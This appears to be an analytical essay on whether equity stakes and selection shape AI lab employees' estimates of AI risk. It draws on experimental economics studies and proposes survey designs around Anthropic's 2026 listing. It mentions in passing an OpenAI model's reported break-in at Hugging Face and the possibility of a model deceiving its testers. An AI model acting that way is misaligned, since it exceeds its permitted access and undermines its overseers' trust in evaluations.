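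Sun's account suggests one way selection works before anyone applies for a job. She says "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley for cautious people who supposedly would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. She thinks this puts impressionable young people off working on safety and steers them towards making models more capable. According to the interview summary, technical safety research has suffered less from this, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI risk.

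Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, has since given talks to current lab employees at their invitation. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), he says that people at the companies continually have "conflicted feelings" and ask whether they should stop and whether they are the good guys. He is a critic of the labs, and the employees who invite him are probably among the more worried. Still, employees who had talked themselves into complacency probably wouldn't invite him back.

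### Carlsmith and the replies about equity

Just before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith published his view that the technology had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that in a wiser world nobody would let Anthropic or its competitors try. He took the job because he thought he could do more good there, by helping to decide what character its model Claude should have.

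His case complicates the usual account of entry selection, in which worried people stay away. He mentions the complaint that Anthropic employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and admits he was adding to the problem. If worried people tend to join a lab, its staff would be more worried than other AI researchers, which would also fit Anthropic's high signing rate.

One reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that someone who judges whether a model is fit for release should not stand to lose huge sums if the answer is no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but said the amount was too large to turn down casually. He could donate much of it. He also wanted the security, the freedom to choose his later work, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to accept the equity for now and give it up later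 if he came to think he should. He added that a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

Because his earlier opinions are public, outsiders can check whether they change. He signed Pacing the Frontier after about eight months at the company. But he had already supported global restrictions on superintelligence, which go much further, so he could have softened considerably and still signed. If his opinions did soften, outsiders would also have to work out whether his shares, his colleagues or what he had learned changed them.

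Pledging equity to charity doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. The Anthropic employee who had pledged half of his explained that other employees planned to give far more to the causes he cares about, so he would have 99 per cent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned no shares. According to another comment in the discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees donate, up to half of their equity. An employee who pledges $10 million in shares could then send $40 million to charity. If the company's contribution is also in shares, a 10 per cent fall in the price would cost her charities $4 million, whereas it would have cost her $1 million if she had kept the shares.

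Donations can also expose people who have never worked at a lab to the labs' share prices. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next wave of such funding could reach $40 billion a year and depends on the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the labs' outside critics may therefore come to rely on the same share prices as the labs' employees.

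### Why people cannot report their own bias

The employee who had pledged half of his equity remembered never having thought about it in internal arguments. He also pointed to his behaviour, which other people could check. If the value of his shares really steered him, he wrote, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. This suggests that he does not care much about becoming richer, but it is weaker evidence of how much he cares about the money he intends to give away.

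Memory is a poor guide to bias because bias can work through decisions that each have a sensible reason. Suppose a researcher runs 100 safety tests, and half of the results are alarming. She repeats 40 of the alarming tests because something about each seems odd, but only 10 of the reassuring ones. One repeat in five reverses the result, so eight alarming results become reassuring and two reassuring ones become alarming. She ends up with 44 alarming results and 56 reassuring ones. She could honestly give a sensible explanation for any single repeat. She would see the pattern only if she counted all 50, and even then she couldn't tell whether it came from her shares, her loyalty to the team or an optimism she had before she arrived.

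An employee could correctly report how equity affected her views only if she knew what she would have believed without it, and nobody can know that. Employees who say their shares have biased them are also guessing, and may have picked up the idea from critics of the labs.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, who also signed Pacing the Frontier, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios. He warned in the post that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", since he had left two months before any of his shares vested.

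Leaving cost him far more than signing a petition would have. If his grant had been like the engineer's in the earlier example, he would have given up $2.4 million in unvested shares, less whatever a new employer paid him. Someone whose main concern was money would at least have waited the two months. His OpenAI shares also gave him no reason to warn about AI risk.

The equity explanation can account for his case, because exposure depends on how likely a person is to stay. With no vested shares, he would have had the equivalent of $2.16 million at stake when he had a 90 per cent chance of staying long enough to receive the whole grant, and only $240,000 once that chance fell to 10 per cent. Doubts about the job therefore reduce a new employee's exposure, which may make it easier to have more doubts. A veteran with $40 million in vested shares keeps them if she leaves, so she stays exposed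 even after she resigns.

Coxon's departure is an example of exit selection. If nine members of a team put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the tenth puts it at 40, the tenth's resignation lowers the average from 13 per cent to 10 without changing anyone's mind.

Some worried employees stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put the danger at close to 10 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). He had also signed Pacing the Frontier, but he stayed at Anthropic. The two men seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about how to respond to it. If that is common, resignations may hardly change a lab's average estimate of the risk, while removing the people who think it is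 wrong to work there.

People also leave for the opposite reason. Andrew Ho resigned from OpenAI after eight months because he had come to think AI labs were tremendously overvalued (Roytburg 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). He still has about $700,000 in OpenAI equity that he cannot sell, which evidently did not persuade him that the company was worth its price. His departure left OpenAI's remaining staff, on average, slightly more confident in the company's value, just as Coxon's departure left Anthropic's slightly less worried.

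Coxon did not attribute his former colleagues' behaviour mainly to money. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify continuing. That would be an effect of the workplace, and paying everyone in cash rather than equity would not remove it.

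One resignation cannot show how many people felt the same but stayed for their shares. Better evidence could come from what people did around vesting cliffs and after OpenAI ended the non-disparagement terms that had restricted what former staff could say.

### Whether so much alarm rules out an equity effect

Anthropic's founders own more of the company than almost anyone, yet they warn that AI could escape human control. Defenders of lab employees can reasonably cite such warnings as evidence against the claim that equity makes people complacent, or that shareholders will simply deny the danger. The warnings do not show that equity has no effect, because nobody knows how worried the same people would have been without it.

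Suppose that four employees would put the risk of catastrophe at 9, 15, 24 and 36 per cent if they owned no shares, and that equity lowers each estimate by a third, to 6, 10, 16 and 24 per cent. Each will sign a petition if her estimate is above 5 per cent and resign if it is above 20 per cent. All four sign with or without equity, but equity reduces the number who resign from two to one. Someone who counted only signatures would therefore see no effect from equity.

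Equity can have a similar effect without changing any beliefs. An employee who thinks the risk is 24 per cent may stay to avoid losing several million dollars in unvested shares. She would then go on working, sign the same petition and give the same answers in an anonymous survey as a colleague whose shares had persuaded her that the risk was tolerable.

Acts that cost a company money are harder to dismiss than signatures. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the security incidents of 2026. A pause can delay products and help competitors, so shareholders have a reason to dislike it. But executives decide whether to pause, and they may also have wanted to reassure customers and the government.

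## Studies elsewhere that separate selection from stakes

A lab employee cannot know what she would have believed without her shares. Researchers can study the effect of a stake by giving one to some people and not to others, at random. Labs don't hand out equity at random, but economists have run such experiments with small sums of money, sides in a debate and shares in ordinary companies. Other researchers have found cases where people got their stakes by chance, or where records show how people behaved before and after they entered an occupation.

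### A few pounds on the price of wheat

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) asked 145 Oxford students to read 12 price charts and predict where each price would be on a later day. He adapted the charts from real share prices and relabelled them as wheat prices. In half of the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned more if wheat was expensive. In the other half they were "bakers", who had to buy wheat and earned more if it was cheap. Students picked a session without knowing which role it would give them. Prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000, and each £1,000 of imaginary profit usually earned a student £1 in real money. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

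Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on average, with a standard error of £123. The difference is nearly 4 per cent of the possible range. Both groups had seen the same charts and had the same reason to be accurate. The true difference may be larger, because a cautious farmer might predict a low price so that she would at least win the bonus if her wheat sold badly. Mayraz left out thirteen students who admitted to shading their answers; including them reduces the difference to £390.

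Larger bonuses for accuracy did not reduce the difference between farmers and bakers, which was £298 when the largest possible bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2 and £645 when it was £5. The increase could be chance, but the results are still inconsistent with a well-known theory that people choose pleasant beliefs by weighing the comfort against what they lose by being wrong. That theory implies that the difference at £5 should be a fifth of the difference at £1.

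Mayraz proposes a simpler model, in which wanting something to be true directly raises its apparent probability:

q(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψ × f(s))

Here p(s) is the probability a person would give to an outcome s if she had nothing riding on it, f(s) is what she gains if it happens, and q(s) is the probability she ends up believing. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The number ψ measures her optimism, and it is zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. If her impartial forecast follows a bell curve with variance σ², and her earnings change by κ for each pound on the price, the whole curve moves in the direction she would like by:

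shift = ψ × κ × σ²

So the bias should grow with the size of the stake and with uncertainty, but not shrink when accuracy pays better. The evidence on uncertainty is good. The difference was £635 on the six charts that students were least confident about and £269 on the other six. The evidence on stakes is weaker. Halving the stake roughly halved the difference, from £495 to £260, but only 26 students had the lower stake, so the result could easily be luck.

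To repeat this at a lab, a researcher could give half of a group of new engineers a bonus that pays out if AI passes a very hard test by a set date, and the other half a bonus that pays out if it doesn't. All the engineers would then estimate the chance that it passes. To study views on safety, the researcher could tie the bonus to whether outside testers find a serious fault in a competitor's next model, not their own employer's, because the engineers might be able to influence the result for their employer's model.

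A stake does not always bias people. Barron's *Belief updating* describes an experiment with 222 people in London and Berlin, in which a computer drew balls from one of two urns. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and five red. Participants knew in advance how likely each urn was to be used. After each of five draws, they gave the probability that the computer was using the mostly blue urn. Two groups stood to receive £10 if it was and £0.10 if it wasn't. A third group got £0.10 either way.

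Barron found that people with £10 at stake on blue gave about the same weight to blue and red balls, and their average answers were close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. If both urns are equally likely at the start, one blue ball should raise the probability of the mostly blue urn to 62.5 per cent. Someone who gave good news double weight would treat that ball as two and say 73.5 per cent. Barron also made 45 comparisons between answers that rested on equivalent information, including answers from people with different stakes, and none of the differences was statistically significant. He had corrected for hedging by testing how each person reported known probabilities.

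The most likely reason for the conflict with Mayraz is that the urn task requires no interpretation. Anyone who knows the urns can calculate what a blue ball means, whereas reading a price chart takes judgement, and Mayraz's students were most biased where they were least sure. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this is a guess. If it is right, equity should have little effect on an engineer's forecast of the next model's test scores, which she can estimate from smaller training runs. Her opinion of whether an odd test result means that the model is deceiving its testers should be affected more.

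Fear of loss may also matter more than hope of gain. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people tried to recognise patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or cost them money. People were worse at recognising these patterns, especially when they were ambiguous. Higher rewards for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make a pattern clearer. The bias disappeared when the patterns brought monetary gains instead, which fits poorly with Mayraz's result, since his farmers and bakers could only gain. It may therefore matter whether a lab employee thinks of her shares as a chance to become rich or as wealth she already has and could lose. The second seems more natural after a stock market listing.

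### Fifteen minutes on one side of an argument

In competitive debating, the organisers assign each team a side at random, so debaters often have to defend things they don't believe. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The 19 motions covered subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union and the regulation of big technology companies. Debaters learned the motion and their side, then prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up. They answered one survey just before they began to speak and another after the hour-long debate.

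In the surveys, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side's case if true. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely the side in favour was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. They earned money for accuracy on the first two tasks.

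The two groups of debaters held the same beliefs about the facts before they knew their sides. The table shows how far apart their beliefs were afterwards. The last column compares debaters whose own politics matched the motion with those whose politics did not.

| Outcome | Effect of assigned side, before the debate | Effect of assigned side, after the debate | Effect of own politics, before the debate |
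|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that helpful facts are true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Probability that the side in favour wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) | No clear effect |
| Money for the charity on the side in favour, in steps on a nine-step scale | No clear effect | 0.20 steps | 0.38 steps |

Fifteen minutes of preparation therefore had a larger effect on the debaters' factual beliefs than their own politics did, though politics had the larger effect on where they wanted money to go. Researchers rarely measure what people bring to a role and what the role does to them on the same scale. Most of the debaters were fairly liberal, so their political differences were small, and a more divided group might have produced a different result. Still, a job at a lab may change what an employee thinks is true more than it changes what she cares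 about.

The first two effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary. Averaged over all three outcomes, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects were larger because journals prefer striking results and experimenters pick topics on which people are easy to sway. Anyone applying laboratory findings to AI companies should probably scale down the effect sizes accordingly.

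The bias was hard to remove, however. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros at the online tournaments made no detectable difference to beliefs about facts. It may have reduced overconfidence in the assigned side, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Debaters with more years of experience showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about which side would win. Four fifths of the effect on factual beliefs remained on the second day of the online tournaments, after at least one debate on another subject.

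The adjudicators, who are experienced debaters themselves, predicted before the online debates that the two sides would differ by 10.5 points on the facts. The actual difference was 7.8. Debaters evidently know that arguing for something makes a person believe it, but it happens to them anyway, which is a reason to doubt that a lab could protect its staff simply by warning them about bias.

Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to one-sided preparation. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side, then failed to account for having looked for them. An engineer who spends months preparing a model for release also has many more occasions to think of reasons to release it than reasons not to. But the debaters had no financial stake in their side of the motion. Their role changed their minds, so for a lab this is evidence of a workplace effect, which paying employees in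 cash instead of equity would not remove.

A lab could easily run this test. Before a release decision, it could randomly assign half of a group of reviewers to prepare the case for release and the other half to prepare the case for delay. It would then ask all of them, in confidence, how likely the model was to cause serious harm. If the two halves' answers differed by 7 points, the lab would know that the ordinary division of labour between product teams and safety teams can create disagreement by itself.

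### Shares without the job

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to two groups about six weeks before Israel's 2015 election. The 309 people in the control group were offered no assets, and the other 1,036 were offered assets worth about $50 or $100. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares and share indices, though some people got a voucher to invest instead. Each week participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The messages they received had no political content.

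Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys that appeared unrelated to the investments. At the end, they asked participants what they thought the researchers could learn from the study. Of the 840 people who had taken up the assets, only one mentioned the elections. This matters because people who guess what an experiment is about may give the answers they think the researchers want.

In the control group, 24.8 per cent voted for parties of the left, which in Israel favoured restarting peace talks, and 35.8 per cent for parties of the right, which were sceptical of them. Among those offered assets, 30.9 per cent voted left and 31.2 per cent voted right. After adjustment for earlier votes and other characteristics, the offer raised the left's share by 5.9 points and lowered the right's by 4.4, though the second figure is less certain. The sample had unusually many centrist voters,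 who change parties easily. When the sample is weighted to match the real electorate, the left's gain is 4.3 points and the right's loss is 5.1.

The evidence goes against the obvious explanation, that shareholders voted for peace because it would raise the value of their shares. Jha and Shayo had arranged for about a third of the investors to be out of the market by the weekend before the election, and the effect was at least as strong among them as among people who still held assets. A $50 holding had almost as large an effect as a $100 one, and the difference in voting intentions was still there a year later. People who had received assets expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, and they followed financial news more. Owning shares seems to have drawn their attention to economic risks they had previously thought little about.

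This is an equity effect by the definition used here, because holding the shares changed what people believed. But the effect did not depend on how much money they still had at stake. If lab shares change beliefs mainly by directing employees' attention, perhaps towards product launches and competitors, employees who sell them may keep the same views. A study of employees before and after a share sale would then find no change, even though the shares had changed their views years earlier.

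Owning shares made these voters more willing to accept concessions to avoid a conflict that could damage the whole economy. Owning shares in an AI company might likewise make some people think harder about a disaster that would ruin the industry.

An economist could try something similar without any lab's cooperation. She could give a few thousand randomly chosen members of the public $100 in shares of a publicly traded company that depends heavily on AI, give others the same amount in a company unconnected to AI, and ask both groups about AI risk in a seemingly unrelated survey. Hardly any of them would have colleagues in the industry or inside information, so a difference between the groups would have to come from the shares.

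### Google's staff bet on Google

From 2005, Google let its staff bet on questions such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter, or whether a project would finish on time. They bet in Goobles, an invented currency that the company turned into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied about two and a half years of these bets, placed by 1,463 people, in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008). Each bet paid one Gooble if the outcome happened and nothing if it didn't, so its price shows how likely traders thought the outcome was.

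Staff were too optimistic about their employer. On questions with two possible answers, they paid an average of 0.46 Goobles for the answer that was better for Google and got back an average of 0.20. Across all the markets, optimistic answers were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. The bias appeared only in the kinds of market whose outcomes the company controlled most directly. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, later found a similar optimism at Ford, where staff bet on whether focus groups would like new features for cars. They found no such optimism at Koch Industries, a materials company whose staff bet mostly on outside events such as commodity prices and elections.

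Google staff became significantly more optimistic on days when the company's share price rose, and on the days that followed. This is the closest any existing study comes to observing a lab employee as she watches the value of her shares. The workforce barely changed from one day to the next, so entry selection cannot explain why bets placed after a rise were more overpriced. Good news about the company cannot explain it either, because if the rise had reflected real progress inside Google, the optimistic bets would have come true more often and been less overpriced.

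Selection could still play a small part if optimists were keener to trade on days when the share price rose. A rising share price may also cheer people up, whether or not they own many shares. To separate the effect of wealth from that of mood, a researcher would need to know how many shares each trader owned. Bo Cowgill, who worked at Google at the time, suggested to Bloomberg (2008) that staff might also do their jobs differently on days when the price rose. If something similar happens at an AI lab, the people running safety tests might be a little quicker to accept a reassuring result in a week when the share price has jumped.

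New employees at Google were more optimistic than longer-serving ones. Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention two reasons why any company's staff might be too optimistic. People may choose an employer because they think it has a bright future (entry selection), and belonging to an organisation may make them see it favourably (a workplace effect). The result fits entry selection better, since new staff had had little time to absorb the company's view of itself. It does not fit the simplest equity explanation, in which optimism builds up as employees accumulate shares.

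Experience complicates this, because long-serving staff had seen more of their predictions fail. Traders with more practice made money by betting against the optimistic prices, and Google's markets had lost their bias by the end of the period. New recruits might therefore have arrived with the same hopes as everyone before them and not yet had them corrected.

Closeness to a project had the opposite effect from experience. Members of a project's team and their friends placed about a tenth of the bets, and they were more likely than others to bet on the optimistic side. They may have been sincere, or they may have wanted to impress their managers, since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. But staff bet heavily against one target, to hire a particular senior executive, which went unmet for six quarters. At a company meeting, a senior manager jokingly complained about the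 "lack of brown-nosing".

The same records contain evidence that colleagues influence each other. People who shared an office placed the most similar bets, and the similarity declined with distance along the same floor. Bets by people on different floors of a building were no more alike than bets by people in different cities. Google's American staff moved offices about every 90 days, and Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz used these moves to show that the similarity was not entirely due to like-minded people choosing to sit together. A lab could check for the same pattern by asking its staff about AI risk before and after it rearranges the desks.

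A lab could copy the main study by running prediction markets on safety questions that will be resolved within months. Staff could bet on whether a model will pass an outside evaluation on the first attempt, or on how many serious security incidents the company will record in a quarter. If the bets were too optimistic about safety on average, and more so after the share price had risen, the lab would have good evidence that its staff's views on safety follow its valuation.

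### Squatters, mortgage bankers and economics students

A grant of lab equity can make a person rich, and no experimenter could afford to hand out anything similar, but a legal accident in Argentina did something comparable. *The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) studied squatters who had occupied land on the outskirts of Buenos Aires in the early 1980s. The government later offered the landowners compensation so that it could give the squatters legal title. Some owners accepted, and others fought the offer in court. Whether a family got legal title therefore depended on a landowner it had not chosen and could not influence.

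Families with titles were more likely to hold beliefs that favour free markets, such as that money is important for happiness or that people can succeed on their own. They scored 20 per cent higher on an index of such beliefs than neighbours without titles, who led otherwise similar lives. Schwardmann and colleagues say the result suggests motivated reasoning. The families could also have learned from experience, because someone who has acquired a valuable asset has some reason to think that the system works. The study is still important for the equity explanation because the stake was a home rather than a few pounds, and the families had held their titles for years.

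A lab could produce the same conditions by accident. Suppose it buys two similar start-ups and promises shares to the staff of both, but a tax dispute delays the grants at one for two years. If employees with shares became less worried about AI than those still waiting, their equity would be the likely cause. As with vesting, the comparison would be less clear if those waiting were confident of eventually getting their shares.

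Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied whether people in a booming industry believe what they say. They looked up what mid-level managers in the business of packaging mortgages into securities had done with their own homes between 2004 and 2006, and compared them with lawyers and with financial analysts who worked on other things. If the managers had expected house prices to collapse, as many critics assumed after the 2008 financial crisis, they should have sold their houses or at least avoided buying more. On average they did neither, and some groups of them bought particularly aggressively.

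This is strong evidence against a reporting gap, since few people would risk their own home to keep up appearances, but it doesn't show where the managers' confidence came from. People who were already optimistic about housing may have gone into mortgage finance, or the work and the bonuses may have made the managers optimistic. A similar test of views on how fast AI will advance would check whether employees who predict mass automation by 2030 still pay into a pension or train for a second career. Personal finances are a worse guide to views on safety, because an engineer might stop saving for retirement whether she expects AI to make everyone rich or to kill her.

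Selection explains differences in generosity between economics students and other students at the University of Zurich. In several earlier experiments, economics students had behaved more selfishly than others, and many people blamed what their lecturers taught them. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) tested that explanation with records from the university, which asked every student each term whether to contribute to two funds for students in need. The records covered the same people from the start of their studies, so the paper could check whether generosity fell as students took more economics. It did not fall, and the differences between subjects came from who had enrolled.

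A researcher who had surveyed only advanced students would have seen the same difference and might easily have blamed the teaching. To separate selection from later influence at AI companies, a researcher would have to ask people about AI risk before they apply and keep asking after they join. The Zurich result gives some support to the selection explanation, but it involved students and a few francs, so it does not show whether people change their views when doing so could make them wealthy.

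### From small stakes to large ones

These studies are good evidence that a stake or a role can change what people believe, but they show much less about how large the effect would be at a lab. Taken literally, Mayraz's formula makes the shift in belief proportional to the stake. His farmers' predictions moved about £226 from the middle with a few pounds at risk. A stake 100,000 times larger would move them by more than £22 million, for wheat that could never cost more than £16,000. The effect must therefore level off at some point, but no experiment shows where. The Israeli voters reacted about as much to $50 as to $100, which suggests that it could level off at small stakes.

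A large stake might also make people more careful, but only if being wrong harms them. Higher rewards for accuracy did not remove the students' or the debaters' bias, and a lab employee does not even get such a reward for her opinion about catastrophe. She loses money if she misjudges when to sell her shares, but if she wrongly thinks extinction is unlikely, her mistake will hardly change what happens to her.

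Feedback is the clearest difference between the labs and the places where bias faded. Google's traders found out every quarter which of their bets had failed, and the optimism eventually disappeared. Experienced debaters were less biased about facts, which people can look up, but no less biased about how strong their side's case was. Lab engineers get similar feedback on their views about how fast AI is advancing, but not on their views about catastrophe.

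People may underestimate a risk because they dread it, so the fact that lab shareholders would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone may not help them see the danger clearly. Outsiders dread the catastrophe too, so wishful thinking would also lower their estimates. Suppose an impartial observer would put the risk at 20 per cent, avoiding catastrophe is worth 10 units of well-being to anybody, and an employee's shares are worth 1 more unit to her if catastrophe is avoided. With an optimism of 0.05 in Mayraz's formula, an outsider would put the risk at 13.2 per cent and the employee would put it at 12.6 per cent. Wishful thinking would lower both estimates by about 7 points, but a survey would show a difference of only 0.6 points between them. The employee's estimate would fall as far as 8.4 per cent only if the shares were worth as much to her as avoiding the catastrophe.

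The numbers are invented, but they show that employees and outsiders can agree closely about extinction without either group judging it impartially. The effect of equity should be easier to see in smaller decisions, such as whether a strange test result justifies delaying a release by two months. An outsider has almost no personal stake in the answer, so any wishful thinking would be the shareholder's.

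The people in these experiments also differ from lab staff in ways that could matter. In the wheat experiment, students who were more confident in their predictions were more biased. Farmers' and bakers' predictions differed by £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the less confident. The evidence for this link is fairly weak, but if it holds more widely and labs tend to hire confident people, the people most likely to receive large share grants are also those whose beliefs the grants would change most.

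## Events that change what lab employees' shares are worth

Occasionally an event changes how much lab employees have at stake while they stay in the same jobs. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes one person's circumstances and not another's, for reasons unrelated to their views. Anthropic's stock market listing is the largest candidate so far. Trading began on 19 November 2026, and the share price ranged from $73.85 to $124.17 between then and 4 December. If employees' opinions about AI rose and fell with the price, entry selection could not be the reason, because the workforce hardly changed in those two weeks.

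### Comparing two changes

Surveying the staff before and after the listing would not be enough, because other events around that time might also have changed employees' estimates of the risk, however many shares they owned. The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Mills's article about employees' fears of unreleased models appeared five days after the listing.

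Researchers deal with this by adding a comparison group of people who heard the same news but had less at stake. They subtract the comparison group's change from the change in the group with more at stake, a method called difference-in-differences. In this invented example, employees of one lab estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after a large rise in the lab's share price.

| Employees | Before | After | Change |
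|---|---|---|---|
| Large holdings | 14% | 10% | −4 points |
| Small holdings | 16% | 15% | −1 point |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 points |

The employees with small holdings lowered their estimates by 1 point, presumably because of news that everyone had heard. Those with large holdings lowered theirs by 4 points, so the larger stakes would account for the other 3. The two groups started 2 points apart, perhaps because early recruits differed from later ones, but this does not affect the result because the method compares only changes. If the researcher includes only people who answered both times, employees leaving cannot cause a change either.

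The method assumes that without the price rise, both groups would have changed their estimates by the same amount. That could easily be wrong, because people with large holdings have usually been at the lab longer and may work more closely with its newest models. If a reassuring test result circulated only among senior researchers and lowered their estimates by 3 points, the table would look the same even if equity had no effect. If earlier surveys showed that the two groups' estimates had moved together for a year before the price rise, a sudden divergence would be harder to attribute to the kind of work they do.

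Difference-in-differences also cannot detect an effect that has already reached its full size in everyone. If lab equity works like the shares in Jha and Shayo's experiment, where $50 had almost as much influence as $100, an engineer with $50 million may be no more biased than one with $5 million, and a rise in the share price would not change either's views. The study would then find no effect even if both had become less worried when they first received shares. Finding no effect would therefore be good evidence that bias doesn't grow with the size of the stake, but weaker evidence that owning shares doesn't affect people's views.

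### How many people a study needs

Individual estimates of catastrophe vary widely, so two groups will differ a little by chance. To find out how many people a study needs in each group, a researcher can use this formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, so if equity has no effect, the researcher has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it does. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so if equity has an effect of the stated size, she has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

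For a 3-point effect and answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 9, or about 700 people per group. That is enough if the researcher surveys two groups once and has good reason to think they were alike beforehand. For difference-in-differences with new respondents in each survey, she would need about twice as many people per group in each survey, because chance affects four averages instead of two.

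Asking the same people twice requires far fewer respondents. Someone who says 40 per cent in October will probably say something near 40 in December, so changes vary less than answers do. If the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the researcher needs only about 175 people per group. But when answers have a standard deviation of 20, changes vary that little only if the correlation between the first and second answers is nearly 0.9. If people are partly guessing each time and the correlation is 0.5, the changes vary as much as the answers, and the researcher again needs 700 per group.

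Two groups of 700 would be 26 per cent of Anthropic's approximately 5,300 employees, a higher response rate than in any of the large surveys of AI researchers. Two groups of 175 would be under 7 per cent. If 12 per cent replied, as in Pew Research Center's survey of experts, the researcher would have about 640 people, and nearly half of them could drop out before the second round and still leave enough for two groups of 175.

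### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). They opened at $111.50 the next morning. They closed that day at $97.17, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), and the following day at $88.30.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that the widely quoted figure of $232 billion in employee equity comes from valuing the 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units in the prospectus at $83 each. Restricted stock units are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough, and none of these had met that condition by the day of the listing. They make up $85 billion, so more than a third of the total did not yet belong to employees. The figure does not subtract tax or the $5.2 billion that employees would have to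 pay to use their options, and it leaves out any shares they already owned outright.

Unlike most options, these barely magnify changes in the share price, because employees can buy the shares at an average price of only $2.91. If the share price falls 10 per cent from $83, the gain on such an option falls 10.4 per cent. A researcher can therefore treat these options as shares for most purposes.

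Dividing the options and units equally gives about 528,000 per employee. The table shows their value at different share prices, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The low point and the close on 30 November come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the record high from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

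| Date | Share price | Average employee's options and units |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $43.9 million |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $58.9 million |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $51.4 million |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $46.7 million |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $39.0 million |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $56.3 million |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | $65.6 million |

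Between the opening and the next day's close, the average employee's holding lost about $12 million, but few employees had holdings close to the average. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million. That leaves almost half the staff with less than $10 million each. Losses therefore varied between employees, as a difference-in-differences analysis requires. An early hire with $100 million at the opening price had lost about $21 million by the next day's close, while a recent recruit with $5 million had lost about $1 million.

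Much of the gain came before the listing. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The offer price at the November listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Most of the first morning's jump was also expected. Constantin reported that informal markets had pointed to a rise of 27 per cent, which would have put the shares at about $105, so only about $6 of the $28.50 jump was unexpected. If employees' beliefs changed as they grew rich, most of the change may have happened between February and November, and a researcher whose first survey was on 18 November would have missed it.

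### A higher price and a chance to sell

A rise in the share price makes employees wealthier and gives them more to lose, while the end of a lock-up lets them reduce that risk by selling. The two events should therefore affect beliefs in opposite directions, though news coverage of a listing tends not to distinguish them.

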